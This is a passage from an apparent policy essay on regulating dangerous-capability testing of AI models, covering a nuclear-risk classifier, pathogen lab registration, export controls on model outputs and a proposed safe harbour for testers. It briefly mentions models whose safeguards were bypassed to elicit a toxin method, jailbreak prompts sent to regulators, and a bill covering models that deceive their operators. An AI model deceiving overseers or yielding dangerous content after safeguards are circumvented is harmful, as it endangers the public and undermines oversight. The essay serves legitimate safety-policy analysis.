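These percentages imply that about 73% of the test prompts were harmful. A set of 300 would then contain roughly 220 harmful prompts and 80 benign ones, and the classifier would have missed about 11 of the harmful ones. Eighty is a small sample for a claim about false alarms. A classifier that wrongly flagged 3% of benign prompts would still make no errors on 80 of them about one time in eleven.

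This matters because real traffic contains far more innocent conversations than harmful ones. Suppose that one in every 1,000 nuclear conversations is harmful and that the classifier wrongly flags 1% of the rest. Out of 100,000 conversations, it would catch about 95 of the 100 harmful ones but also flag about 1,000 innocent ones, so over 90% of its alarms would be false. After Anthropic began using the classifier on part of Claude's traffic, news from the Middle East led people to discuss nuclear weapons, and the classifier wrongly flagged some of those conversations. A second system, which reviews flagged conversations as a group, recognised them as harmless.

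In real use, the classifier also flagged deliberately worrying prompts sent to Claude by Anthropic's own red teamers, who did not know it was running. This is a better check than the artificial prompts in one respect, because the developers had generated those prompts themselves and used them to refine the classifier over several rounds. But Anthropic gave no detection rate for the red teamers' prompts, and professional testers may not phrase their questions as someone working for a careful weapons programme would.

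The 96% figure measures how well the classifier sorts prompts. It does not measure whether Claude can help someone design a weapon, how much uplift it gives, or whether a newer version gives more. The NNSA's year of red teaming presumably produced evidence on those questions, but Anthropic's account of the project does not include any, and the results stayed with the people who ran the tests and whomever they chose to tell.

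The classifier also does not help with open-weight models, since users can run them without it. A capability test before release matters more for those models, because the developer cannot recall the weights afterwards.

### Is the nuclear test worth running?

One objection is that designing a bomb was never the hardest part of getting one. Zhang and Henderson recall John Aristotle Phillips, a Princeton undergraduate who designed a nuclear weapon on paper in 1976 using only public information. The government classified his work. Phillips thought almost any intelligent person could do the same, and concluded that plutonium should be guarded more closely. Zhang and Henderson suggest that if ordinary people can use AI models to reconstruct nuclear secrets, governments should perhaps focus less on restricting information and more on the later stages of building a weapon.

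Developers have a reasonable answer. Anthropic defends the work on the grounds that the physics behind power reactors also serves weapons, that a model might supply dangerous technical knowledge, and that a private company cannot easily assess this risk alone. Conversations about weapons are rare, but one serious failure could matter a great deal. The Energy Department's booklet gives this case some support. It describes the fuel for nuclear weapons as costly and difficult to make, and argues that withholding information about efficient production may discourage countries from trying.

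The difficulty of obtaining fissile material therefore weakens the case for testing whether a model can sketch a bomb, but strengthens the case for testing whether it can help enrich uranium or separate plutonium. The government would learn more about the actual risk from a test that focused on producing the material. The NNSA's questions are not public, so outsiders cannot check whether they had this focus. This is a drawback of leaving the test to the state, because independent experts could not tell if the agency asked the wrong questions.

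Access to testing is another weakness. Anthropic worked with the NNSA voluntarily and planned to share its approach with other large developers through the Frontier Model Forum, their industry body. Zhang and Henderson warn that private conversations with officials may work for a handful of big companies but not for smaller ones, which will also reach dangerous capabilities eventually. They want the government to publish thresholds and explain how a developer can have a model checked. That seems right, and the government could do it without revealing what the classified test contains.

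### What the Energy Department can do now, and what Congress has proposed

The Atomic Energy Act gives the Energy Department control over nuclear information but does not make it responsible for testing AI. The Secretary can classify what a private company's model produces. Zhang and Henderson add that the Secretary could subpoena a developer in order to examine a model suspected of disclosing secrets. These powers suit intervention after suspicion arises, but routine testing before release depends on developers' consent.

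The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, the U.S. Senate bill behind the Energy Department testing programme mentioned earlier, would make participation compulsory. Senators Hawley and Blumenthal introduced it in September 2025. It would apply to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, who would have to hand over code, training data and model weights if the Energy Secretary asked. A developer that refused could not release its model and would face a fine of at least $1 million a day.

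The department would offer classified tests, using red teams as skilled as sophisticated attackers, and would give each developer a formal report on the risks found. Where feasible, it would also arrange classified assessments by independent third parties. These could reduce the problem of the government checking its own work, provided the outsiders had clearances and were free to disagree. The bill does not explain how a developer's uncleared engineers would learn about findings too secret for an ordinary report.

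A developer would only have to take part in the programme to release a model, and could sell one that did badly in the tests unless some other law stopped it. The results would inform a plan for permanent federal oversight, which the Secretary would send to Congress within 360 days and update every year. The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

The computing threshold fits nuclear risk rather poorly. A smaller model trained specifically on nuclear engineering could fall below it and still contain more weapons knowledge than a much larger general model. The bill also goes well beyond the case for state testing by covering models that deceive their operators, threats to critical infrastructure, and erosion of "healthy labor markets". Government weapons scientists have no special knowledge of most of these subjects, and secrecy would mainly keep capable outside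 researchers from checking the results.

Chemical Facility Security News' *Review* (2025) objects that the bill provides no new money, and that its demands for information and its penalties would amount to regulating AI in practice, although the bill does not formally give the department that power. The lack of funding seems the more serious problem, because the cleared experts who can grade these answers already have other work. A compulsory programme without enough of them could delay releases while testing very little.

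The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* was still a proposal in the February 2026 copy summarised by AGORA, a database of AI legislation. A wider draft AI bill from Senator Blackburn's office also includes an advanced AI evaluation programme with mandatory participation.

The rules on classifying nuclear information could expire. The Department of Energy's *Zero-Based Regulating* (2026), published in May, proposed expiry dates for many of the department's regulations, including those on who may classify a private person's work and by what criteria. According to Foley & Lardner's *DOE Withdraws Direct Final Rule on Zero-Based Regulating* (2026), the department withdrew a fast-track version in July after objections, but the ordinary proposal remained open. If the classification rules lapsed without a replacement, the Atomic Energy Act and its criminal penalties would still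 apply, but developers would have even less guidance on whether a model's answer was secret.

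## Registering laboratories and vetting staff, as with dangerous pathogens

The US government can keep nuclear testing largely to itself because few outsiders need weapon secrets. But universities, hospitals and vaccine companies have good reasons to work with dangerous pathogens such as anthrax or Ebola, often for decades. The government therefore gives them a standing licence, under which a regulator approves the premises, the people and the work in advance, and inspects them afterwards.

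This approach has some advantages for AI tests. Developers need to repeat a test whenever a model changes, so a licence that lasts for years suits them better than seeking permission each time. A regulator can also find poor security before anything leaks, whereas a court considering a statutory defence examines the tester's precautions only after prosecutors have brought a case.

### What the US rules require

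Congress tightened the controls on dangerous pathogens after the anthrax letter attacks of 2001. The resulting rules on agents that threaten people are in *Part 73—Select Agents and Toxins* (2005), in the online federal regulations (eCFR). In August 2026 the lists had 44 entries, including ricin, Ebola virus and both forms of smallpox virus. Thirteen of these are "Tier 1" agents, which need extra security. The Agriculture Department's Animal and Plant Health Inspection Service (APHIS) has similar rules for animal diseases in *9 CFR Part 121* and for plant diseases in *7 CFR Part 331*.

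Apart from a few exemptions, nobody may possess, use or transfer a select agent without a certificate of registration. Each certificate covers one physical location, specific agents and specific activities, and lasts at most three years. A laboratory that wants to add an agent, or do something new with one it already holds, must get the change approved first.

Every registered organisation appoints a responsible official, who must have the authority to act on its behalf and be physically present at the site. The official makes sure that each registered space is inspected every year and that staff know how to report concerns anonymously to a federal hotline.

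Each person with access to an agent also needs approval, which depends on a security risk assessment by the Attorney General. This includes people who could get hold of an agent even if they never handle it. Officials can refuse anyone whom a federal agency reasonably suspects of a terrorist crime or of working for a foreign power. For Tier 1 agents, the employer must also assess a person's suitability before they get access and keep monitoring it afterward, partly through reports from colleagues. Anyone who works unescorted with smallpox virus needs a Top Secret clearance.

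Some experiments need separate approval even at a registered laboratory:

- giving a select agent resistance to a drug that it isn't known to acquire naturally, if this could make the disease harder to control
- making DNA with the genes for producing the most lethal listed toxins
- combining the original SARS virus with the virus that causes COVID-19 in order to transfer the genes that make SARS virulent.

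Inspectors can arrive without notice and copy any relevant record. A laboratory that discovers a theft or loss must immediately tell federal officials and the police, and send a written report within seven days. A laboratory that breaks the rules can lose its registration and face civil fines. Knowingly possessing a select agent without registration is a federal crime with a maximum sentence of five years.

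The rules are less strict for people who find a select agent by accident. A hospital that finds plague bacteria in a patient's sample does not need to register if it reports the finding, keeps the sample secure, and transfers or destroys it within seven days. A law on AI testing could treat accidental outputs the same way, requiring people to report them and to hand them over or delete them by a fixed deadline.

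### Why a tube of DNA counts but a file does not

DNA or RNA that can produce an infectious form of a listed virus is also a select agent. So is genetic material that encodes the toxic form of a listed toxin, if a cell or a laboratory process could make the toxin from it. Including viral genetic material is sensible because, for some viruses, putting the genome into a cell is enough to start producing the virus. A laboratory that has never held a listed virus may therefore need to register because it holds DNA that can produce one.

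Under Part 73, a computer file containing a regulated agent's genetic sequence does not count as the agent. *Why has Not There been More Research of Concern?*, a history of worries about biological research, explains that proposals before 2001 focused on the movement of pathogens and who could get access to them. Congress took the same approach in the laws it passed after the 2001 attacks. Part 73 requires registered laboratories to limit access to information about their agents, but it does not require this of an AI developer whose model can supply similar information.

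Following one test from start to finish makes the difference clearer. Suppose a tester wants to know whether a model could help a novice make a listed virus.

| Stage of the test | Does the tester need select-agent registration? |
|---|---|
| Asking the model written questions and grading its answers | No |
| Using the model to design a genetic sequence on a computer | No |
| Having novices practise the techniques on a harmless organism | No |
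| Obtaining DNA or RNA that can produce the infectious virus | Yes |
| Growing the virus to see whether the advice works | Yes, and the certificate must cover this activity |
| Making the virus resistant to a drug on the model's advice | Yes, and the experiment may need separate approval |
| Sending a sample to another laboratory | Yes for both laboratories, and officials must approve the transfer |
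| Sending the model's answers to another laboratory | No, though export rules may apply |

Registration becomes necessary when the tester moves from text to genetic material that could produce the virus, even if no virus exists yet. Companies that make DNA to order are an important check at this point. *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook* (Ram, 2026) describes a federal standard, due on 13 October 2026, that requires these companies to look for sequences with dangerous functions as well as those that resemble something on a government list. Screening for function matters for AI because a model might design a harmful sequence that resembles nothing on the list. But Ram noted on 2 October that the government had not yet issued its promised guidance on how to apply the standard.

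An AI company can therefore do a lot of biological testing without registering. It can ask the model questions and run trials in which novices do laboratory work with harmless substitutes. But it can't learn from these tests whether the model's advice on the real pathogen works, since a protocol that looks right to an expert may still fail in the laboratory.

A company could hire a registered laboratory to run the test, as long as the laboratory's certificate covers the work. It could also use a weakened strain. Laboratories can apply to have such a strain excluded from the rules if they can show that it does not pose a severe threat, and testers could then use it without registering. The exclusion ends if anyone restores the strain's virulence. For most purposes a weakened strain seems the better choice, because a successful test with the real virus would leave the tester with something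 that could start an outbreak.

### How US policy has changed since May 2025

Registration determines who may hold a pathogen. A separate federal policy on which experiments the government will fund has become much stricter. An executive order in May 2025 suspended federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function" research, meaning experiments that make a biological agent more dangerous. A National Institutes of Health notice, *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), lists the agency's May and June 2025 instructions for carrying out the order.

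The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, dated 20 July 2026, sets the permanent rules and replaces a 2024 policy on overseeing risky research. It lists seven outcomes of concern, such as making an agent spread more easily, helping it resist vaccines, or recreating an extinct one. Federal agencies may not fund a project that seeks one of these outcomes, or has a substantial risk of achieving it, if the result could seriously harm society. If a project only has the potential to achieve such an outcome, an independent body must first check that the ban does not cover it. An institution that breaks the rules can lose federal life sciences funding for up to five years.

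The policy does not prohibit purely computational research, even if researchers use software to design new biological agents, unless the work involves a country or organisation on a list of concern. Nextgov's *White House's new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) reports that a new oversight group will instead review the use of AI in biology. But the policy applies once a funding proposal includes a plan to make the agent. A university team with federal money could ask a model how to make a virus more transmissible, but could not use that money to make the virus and test the advice.

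The government used to review bench tests of this kind and now refuses to fund them, but the ban doesn't cover work done without federal money. The U.S. Government "strongly encouraged" institutions without federal funding to adopt equivalent oversight, and warned that they might otherwise find it harder to get federal money later. An AI company that pays for its own research has little reason to worry about that. The riskiest tests may therefore be easier for a rich company than for a university, although both would still have to register to work with a select agent.

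Scientists disagree about whether the policy is an improvement. Simon Wain-Hobson, a virologist who has long criticised risky research, welcomed it in *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research* (2026). He particularly liked the review of borderline projects, because no list could cover everything biologists might do. Other experts told Infection Control Today that the restrictions could leave the country less prepared for outbreaks (*Experts Question New Gain-of-Function Policy*, 2026). Even some supporters of tighter rules fear that the vague wording will make it harder to tell which studies the government will support, according to SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026).

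The vagueness would be a particular problem for AI tests. Under the policy, research has "the potential" for a dangerous outcome if experts would expect that outcome with a "non-trivial likelihood". If a model's output describes an experiment that nobody has tried, experts may have little basis for agreeing on whether the likelihood is non-trivial. The select-agent list is cruder, but a tester can easily check whether a virus is on it.

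The NIH's laboratory safety rules currently focus on genetically engineered material. A draft policy of August 2026 would extend them to other biological hazards, including natural pathogens and toxins, at the institutions the NIH funds. Each institution would have to give a written assurance that it will comply, which the NIH would have to approve every four years (NIH, 2026). Institutions currently only have to register a biosafety committee and update its details annually. The draft would make NIH oversight more like licensing, although the oversight would still depend on NIH funding.

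### A lighter approach in the UK

The UK relies more on notification than on advance approval. Under Part 7 of the Anti-terrorism, Crime and Security Act 2001, an organisation must tell the Home Secretary before it keeps or uses a listed pathogen or toxin. The police can inspect its security, ask who has access and order improvements. The Home Secretary can bar a particular person or require the organisation to dispose of the material. Separate safety rules also apply, and a laboratory needs a licence to hold certain animal pathogens.

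Organisations can therefore start work sooner than in the US, but the authorities have to notice a problem and step in. The Home Office could draw on this experience when deciding how to vet authorised testers of abuse imagery. Notification alone would not be enough for these testers, because section 111 requires ministers to authorise each one.

### What registration costs

Security rules make research more expensive, but it is hard to say by how much. *Pathogen Security*, a review of the select-agent rules, describes a study by Dias and colleagues, who compared research papers with funding before and after 2002. They looked at two regulated organisms and used *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, a bacterium the rules do not cover, as a control.

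| Organism | Papers per $1 million before 2002 | Papers per $1 million after 2002 | Cost per paper, compared with before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthrax bacteria | 17 | 3 | 5.7 times |
| Ebola virus | 14 | 6 | 2.3 times |
| *Klebsiella pneumoniae* (control) | 26 | 17 | 1.5 times |

Dias and colleagues concluded that research on select agents had become two to five times more expensive. That probably overstates the effect of the rules, since the cost per paper also rose by about half for *Klebsiella*, which is not a select agent. If costs for the regulated organisms would have risen at the same rate anyway, the remaining increase is about 3.7-fold for anthrax and 1.5-fold for Ebola.

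Even those figures may include costs unrelated to registration. The study did not consider what kind of research the money paid for, and an animal experiment costs far more than one in a dish. Funding for research on both organisms also grew after 2001, and new teams can take years to publish. Some government bodies, including the Defense Department, added stricter security rules of their own, according to *The Impact of Regulations, Safety Considerations and Physical Limitations on Research Progress*. Dias and colleagues acknowledged that their data were soft, and it would be unwise to use the figures to estimate the cost of licensing in another field.

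Defenders of the rules can point out that the number of papers on these organisms rose markedly after 2002. Registration evidently did not stop the research, although the government paid more for each result. The extra spending may be worthwhile if the rules prevent even one theft. The FBI blamed the 2001 letters on a scientist at an Army biodefence laboratory, who died before he could stand trial. If the FBI was right, the attacker had legitimate access, and locks alone would not have stopped him. Vetting and reports from colleagues are meant to address this threat. But nobody can count the attacks the rules have prevented, so we can't directly compare the benefit with the cost.

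The average cost of a paper also doesn't show how many laboratories gave up their select agents to avoid registering. Such departures might be the more serious problem for AI testing. Pathogen research had a surge of public money to cover the extra expense, while a small nonprofit that tests models might stop.

### What a licence for AI tests could look like

A licence for AI tests could be adapted from the laboratory rules. The registered premises would be a secure computer system, and a regulator would vet everyone who could reach the outputs. A responsible official would answer for the tests. The licence would cover routine tests, but the riskiest ones, such as retraining a model on dangerous biological data, would need separate approval.

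Registering laboratories and vetting staff would work quite well for abuse imagery, where section 111 leaves ministers to decide almost everything about who may test and how. Ministers could model the missing details on the select-agent rules, which include unannounced inspections, deadlines for reporting a loss, and published grounds for refusing an applicant. The rules also allow appeals, within 30 days for an organisation that loses its registration and 180 days for an individual who loses access. One weakness is that the Health Secretary, whose department grants the approvals, also has the final say on appeals.

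Biology is a harder case, because requiring a licence to ask questions would have the opposite effect from the UK scheme. Asking a model about a pathogen is generally lawful already, so the requirement would ban tests that independent researchers are now free to run. The regulator would have to distinguish a capability test from a student's revision, which is much harder than checking whether a virus is on a list. In the US, the requirement would probably also face a First Amendment challenge.

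It would make more sense to license people who hold especially dangerous biological data, or laboratory results showing which of a model's suggestions work. Like a weapons scientist's grading of the model's answers, those results show a reader which advice to trust. Fewer people would need a licence, and ordinary testing with written questions could continue as before.

Some of the laboratory rules would need to change. Registered laboratories keep an inventory of their samples, but a count of files would not show that someone had copied one, so an AI regulator would have to rely more on records of who opened each file. Pathogens pose a milder version of this problem, because a thief can take a tiny sample and grow more. The rule that officials must approve every change in advance would also be too slow for developers that update their models every few weeks. The regulator could instead license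 a type of test and let the tester apply it to each new version. It could also let small organisations run their tests at someone else's registered site.

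## Controlling who receives the results, as with export rules

Asking a model about a pathogen is generally lawful, so a government worried about the answers could allow the test and restrict who receives the results. A tester could ask anything and keep the transcript, but would need permission to share certain details with certain people. US export law already treats technical information this way.

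This approach has advantages. Most tests turn up nothing dangerous, so the people who run them would never have to deal with a regulator. Officials would not have to decide who counts as a tester, and a small nonprofit could start work without paying for a registered site.

Controlling who receives the results would be useless for abuse imagery, because the law treats making and keeping an image as wrongs in themselves. For other hazards, it works only if the law restricts the right recipients, and export law selects them mostly by nationality. Under export rules alone, an American tester can email a method for producing a toxin to any US citizen in the country, including a violent extremist, but might need a licence to show it to a trusted colleague from Canada.

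### What counts as an export

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the main export rules, the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which cover goods, software and "technology". Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models*, a note by the law firm Mayer Brown, gives the statutory definition of technology, which includes information "necessary for the development, production or use" of an item. The regulations use the narrower word "required", meaning the details peculiarly responsible for the features that make the item worth controlling. A method for producing a bacterium in quantity might qualify, but a general account of how it causes disease would not.

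Information can be subject to the EAR without needing a licence. Whether it needs one depends on whether the Commerce Control List has an entry for it, and on the destination, recipient and intended use. Most technology can go to most countries without a licence, but technology for producing listed pathogens and toxins generally needs one for every foreign country, including close allies.

Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Part 734*, releasing technology to a foreign person inside the United States counts as an export to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. This is called a "deemed export," and it can happen through a conversation or by letting someone see a screen that reveals the information. The bureau's *Deemed Exports* explains that the rule does not apply to US permanent residents or to people with protected status, such as refugees.

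A wilful violation of export rules carries up to 20 years in prison, and the Commerce Department can fine people who break them by accident.

### Published information and fundamental research

Two exclusions take much scientific work outside the EAR, and one of them covers published information. According to eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published*, unclassified technology is published once it is available to the public without restrictions on sharing it further, for instance in a library, on an open website or at a conference open to anyone interested. The exclusion also covers a manuscript or dataset that an author sends to foreign co-authors, journal reviewers or researchers doing fundamental research, as long as the author intends the information to become public if a publisher accepts it.

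The other exclusion covers technology that arises from fundamental research and that the researchers intend to publish. The research must be in an area of science, engineering or mathematics where people ordinarily publish and share their results, and the researchers must not have accepted restrictions for proprietary or national security reasons.

Safety testers can easily lose this second exclusion. Results no longer qualify if the tester signs an agreement that lets the developer block publication. A sponsor may check a draft for the sponsor's own confidential information, but may not use the check to suppress an embarrassing finding. If a researcher or company decides to keep some of the results restricted, that part also becomes subject to the EAR. A tester who publishes a paper but withholds a toxin recipe as a precaution therefore makes the recipe harder to share with foreign colleagues.

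The rules are more lenient for testers who consult the US government. Research that they voluntarily submit for official review before publication still counts as intended for publication, provided they release it in line with the review and any resulting controls. Cautious testers can therefore get official advice, though this is of little use to them if they are advised not to publish anything.

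### Separate rules for weapons and nuclear technology

The EAR do not cover information that another department exclusively controls, so a tester has to work out which agency's rules apply. Information about weapons and other military items usually falls under the State Department's International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR). Unclassified nuclear technology falls under the Energy Department's Part 810, which Department of Energy's *Assistance to Foreign Atomic Energy Activities* describes. (Restricted Data is secret even from most Americans, and sending it abroad is a separate offence.)

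| Rules | Information covered | What happens when a foreign colleague in the US sees it |
|---|---|---|
| EAR (Commerce) | Technology for civilian items with military uses, and for some military items | An export to the colleague's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency |
| ITAR (State) | Technical data on weapons and other listed military items | An export to every country where the colleague has held citizenship or has permanent residency |
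| Part 810 (Energy) | Unclassified nuclear technology and assistance | Usually allowed for nationals of listed countries, unless the technology is sensitive |

The ITAR are stricter in several ways. Boston College's *Key Definitions*, a guide for university staff, explains that past citizenship matters under the ITAR, so a colleague who gave up Chinese citizenship decades ago still counts as Chinese. The ITAR exclusion for fundamental research also covers only accredited US universities and colleges, so an AI company or an independent testing organisation can't rely on it.

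Part 810 gives standing permission for some activities and requires specific authorisation for the rest. eCFR's *Appendix A to Part 810—Generally Authorized Destinations* lists the countries with standing permission, including Canada, France and Japan, along with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). eCFR's *§ 810.6 Generally authorized activities* also gives standing permission to full-time IAEA staff. These permissions don't cover sensitive nuclear technology, such as uranium enrichment. Getting a model to explain enrichment is arguably the most important nuclear test, and a tester who did so would need specific authorisation to share the answer, even with an ally.

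The standing permission covers colleagues who are nationals of other countries only if they have unescorted access at a facility licensed by the nuclear regulator, as an engineer at a power station might. It has no obvious use for someone who works at an AI laboratory.

### One dangerous answer and three recipients

Suppose an American evaluator at a US nonprofit works with a French colleague who is in the US on a temporary visa. They ask a US developer's model how to produce a listed toxin, and it gives a detailed method that neither has seen before. The evaluator wants to discuss the method with the colleague, report it to the developer and send it to the UK AI Security Institute.

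Before sending a model's answer to anyone, the evaluator has to know whether it is controlled technology. The definition depends on what the information is for and does not require a human author, so a model's answer can probably qualify. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* attributes this idea to the law professor Alan Rozenshtein, who raised the possibility that each output could be technology if someone needs it to develop a controlled item. BIS does not seem to have said whether it agrees.

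A wrong answer is harder to classify. A method that fails is hardly "necessary" for producing anything, but the evaluator may not know whether it would fail. If an expert then corrects the method, the corrected version is much more likely to count as controlled technology than the original transcript.

Even a correct answer is outside the EAR if it is published. If the evaluator finds the same method in a journal, they can send it anywhere. If the model pieced the method together from twenty published papers, the combination may still be unpublished. The government argued something close to this about Howard Morland's hydrogen bomb article. The evaluator could reply that the exclusion covers information available by unrestricted subscription, and that anyone can subscribe to the model. This argument is weak if the evaluator had to defeat a safeguard, since the developer was then trying not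 to offer the answer to subscribers. It is stronger for an open-weight model that doesn't refuse, but even then nobody had made that answer public before the evaluator asked for it.

Assume that the answer is controlled and unpublished.

Showing the method to a French colleague is a deemed export to France and needs a licence. It is less clear what happens if the colleague typed the question. BIS requires authorisation for any act that causes a release "to yourself or another person", so the colleague might need a licence to read the model's reply, but could hardly have applied for one without knowing what it would contain. The safest arrangement is for US citizens and permanent residents to run the riskiest prompts without their foreign colleagues, which is awkward in a field that employs so many foreign researchers.

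Sending the method to a US citizen at the developer's US office is not an export. But if the evaluator sends it to a shared inbox that foreign staff read, each reading may be a deemed export. The evaluator can send the file through servers abroad if it is unclassified, has end-to-end encryption that meets federal standards, and is not intentionally stored in a country under a US arms embargo. An ordinary web form for reporting safety problems may not meet those conditions.

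Sending the method to the UK institute is plainly an export, and Part 734 has no exclusion for safety testing. The institute is part of an allied government, which may help a licence application but doesn't make the transfer domestic. The regulations allow officials up to 90 days to decide on a licence, by which time the developer may have replaced the model. Once the institute has the method, it can generally share it with permanent employees who are nationals only of certain allied countries, and with others if they have a British security clearance. Passing it to a safety institute in a third country would be a further export.

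The evaluator could avoid most of this by leaving the production method out of the report. The report could state that the model gave a detailed method in 12 of 50 attempts and describe the safeguard that failed. That information would not help anyone make the toxin and is probably not controlled, and the institute would still learn most of what it needs to know.

The institute may want to check the result itself, though, so the evaluator might be tempted to send it the prompt that got past the safeguard. The US Export Administration Regulations (EAR) treat passwords and decryption keys like the technology they protect if the sender knows that sharing them will cause an unauthorised release. Such a prompt similarly gives access to what a safeguard protects, but nobody has established whether the law would treat it the same way.

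### Present controls on models and their weights

Testers sometimes need the model itself, for example to see how easily someone could remove its safeguards by retraining. The Biden administration's AI diffusion rule of January 2025 controlled exports of model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, under the label 4E091. Mondaq's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls On AI* explains that the control applied to closed models trained with at least 10²⁶ computing operations. A developer would have needed a licence to send such weights to any country, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) would have presumed against granting one outside a short list of allies. The rule exempted published weights and any closed model weaker than the best open one. BIS did not think any model met the criteria at the time.

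The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, but left the text in place. According to National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models*, Congress's audit office concluded a year later that the announcement was also a rule, which the administration should have submitted to Congress. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) reports that a new rule removed 4E091 on 19 November 2026. Companies that exported weights in the meantime may still face some legal risk, since the government has five years to bring a case. The law firm Pillsbury notes that they could argue they relied on the announcement.

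The Commerce Control List no longer has an entry for model weights, but BIS can also control an item by writing privately to one company, as it did to Anthropic in June 2026. A US company had warned officials that researchers had bypassed the safeguards on Anthropic's new models, which could then find unknown software flaws and write code to exploit them. On 12 June the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence before any foreign person, including its own foreign employees in the US, could use Fable 5 or Mythos 5. Anthropic could not separate out foreign users at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone.

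A second letter on 26 June exempted "certain trusted partners" and Anthropic's foreign staff, but only for Mythos 5. Commerce lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, according to Anthropic's statement in Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026), and Fable 5 became available again the next day.

This was a bad precedent for safety testing. Someone found a flaw in a model and the government heard about it, which is roughly what should happen. The response then cut off foreign researchers who could have studied the flaw and some of the employees who might have fixed it. Companies that remember this may hesitate to tell officials about the next flaw. Chris McGuire, a former White House official, described a different approach to Schneider in *Emergency Pod*. He said the Biden administration had generally exempted controls on emerging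 technology from the deemed-export rule because of the effect on businesses in the US.

Lawyers also doubt that the letter was valid. Someone who uses a model over the internet never receives its weights or source code, and Harvard Law Review calls it "a considerable stretch" to treat an exchange of prompts and replies as a release of the model. BIS advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to software is not an export if the user receives no technology or source code. The government's best reply is that users can copy a model's abilities by training another model on its answers, although BIS has said that potential access to technology alone is not a release. An Anthropic customer with staff in Canada sued on 23 June, but Commerce lifted the controls a week later and the legal question is still open. If the government is right, a British institute that tests an American model remotely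 receives an export every time it logs in, and BIS could stop the testing with a letter that the institute might never see.

The November rule does not settle this, because it covers hardware, not what a model tells its users. It restricts the supply of advanced chips to data centres that rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese and certain other companies, which WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes as a departure from BIS's earlier advice on cloud computing. BIS does not appear to have published any guidance in 2026 on whether a model's answers are technology, or on how the EAR apply to safety evaluations. Testers could ask for guidance during the comment period on the rule, which runs to 19 January 2027, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026).

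### Does the law reward publishing dangerous results?

Our evaluator needs a licence to send the toxin method confidentially to the UK institute, even though the publication exclusion would let them post it on a public website without breaching the EAR. According to official guidance in the Code of Federal Regulations (2011), the exclusion applied even if a researcher published without a clearance that their Energy Department grant required, though they might face penalties under other laws. Similarly, under the control on model weights, a developer would have needed a licence to let a foreign safety institute examine its weights in private, but not to publish them.

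The exclusion makes sense because it protects free speech and because there is little point in licensing the export of something anyone can download. I also doubt many testers would publish a toxin recipe to avoid paperwork, since that would ruin their reputation and might kill people. The more likely harm is that testers will share too little. A tester who is unsure of the rules and can't afford an export lawyer will probably tell the developer and leave out the foreign institute.

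BIS could narrow the exclusion, as it has for certain files that let a computer-controlled machine make a gun, which remain subject to the EAR even after someone posts them online. But a similar rule for model outputs would be hard to write without also restricting ordinary science, and it would invite a First Amendment challenge. It also wouldn't help an evaluator who wants to report privately. It seems better to make confidential reporting as easy as publication, as governments have already done in computer security.

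### How security researchers won an exemption

The Wassenaar Arrangement is a group of about 40 countries that agree on lists of weapons and sensitive technology, which each member controls under its own law. In 2013 the group added items related to "intrusion software", meaning software that evades a computer's defences to take data or run someone else's instructions. The members were worried about companies that sold surveillance tools to repressive governments. The new controls covered the systems for creating and operating intrusion software, and the technology for developing it, but not the intrusion software itself.

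Security researchers objected strongly when BIS proposed its version in May 2015. To show a software company that a flaw is serious, a researcher often has to explain how to exploit it, and that explanation could count as technology for developing intrusion software. Under the proposal, an American who found a flaw in a German company's product might need a licence to tell the company about it. A multinational responding to an attack might need one to share technical details among its own security staff in different countries. Critics also noted that a researcher could avoid the licence by publishing the flaw, which would have revealed it to criminals before the company had a fix.

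Uncertainty over the controls led Hewlett-Packard to withdraw its sponsorship of a hacking contest in Japan in 2015. BIS received more than 200 comments on its proposal, most of them critical, and shelved it. The US then went back to the other members to renegotiate. Its delegation included Katie Moussouris, a security expert who had set up Microsoft's programme for paying people who report flaws.

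In December 2017 the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement agreed that the controls on technology would not apply to "vulnerability disclosure" or "cyber incident response". Vulnerability disclosure means finding a flaw and reporting it to the people responsible for fixing it or coordinating the fix, or analysing it with them. Cyber incident response means exchanging the information those people need to deal with an attack. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) adopted the exclusions in rules that took effect in March 2022. It also added a licence exception for many other exports of security tools, with tighter limits on sales to governments of concern.

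A similar exclusion for AI tests could cover a model's answer when a tester sends it to the developer, or to a government body that tests models, so that they can fix or assess the safeguards. The evaluator could then send the toxin method to London without a licence, and the control would still apply to everyone else. The 2017 wording is clever because it depends on the recipient as well as the sender's motive, and a recipient's employment by the developer is fairly easy to check.

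The comparison is imperfect because a software company can repair a flaw, after which the details matter much less, whereas a method for making a toxin stays dangerous after the developer has taught its model to refuse. An AI exclusion would therefore need conditions on how recipients store the model's answer and whom they may show it to, which the 2017 text needed less. Naming the eligible institutes would also help, because it is debatable whether a body that only tests models is "responsible" for fixing them.

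BIS could add such an exclusion to the EAR without waiting for Congress. The State and Energy Departments would have to make their own. Until the Energy Department did, a tester would still need specific authorisation to send an answer about uranium enrichment to London.

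## Protecting anyone who tests in good faith, as with anti-circumvention law

Security researchers won an exclusion from export controls that covers anyone who reports a flaw to the people responsible for fixing it, regardless of who employs the reporter. A safe harbour for AI testing would similarly protect anyone who follows published rules when running a test, without requiring a minister's approval or a registered laboratory. In a dispute, a court would decide whether the tester had followed those rules.

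### The case for protecting outsiders

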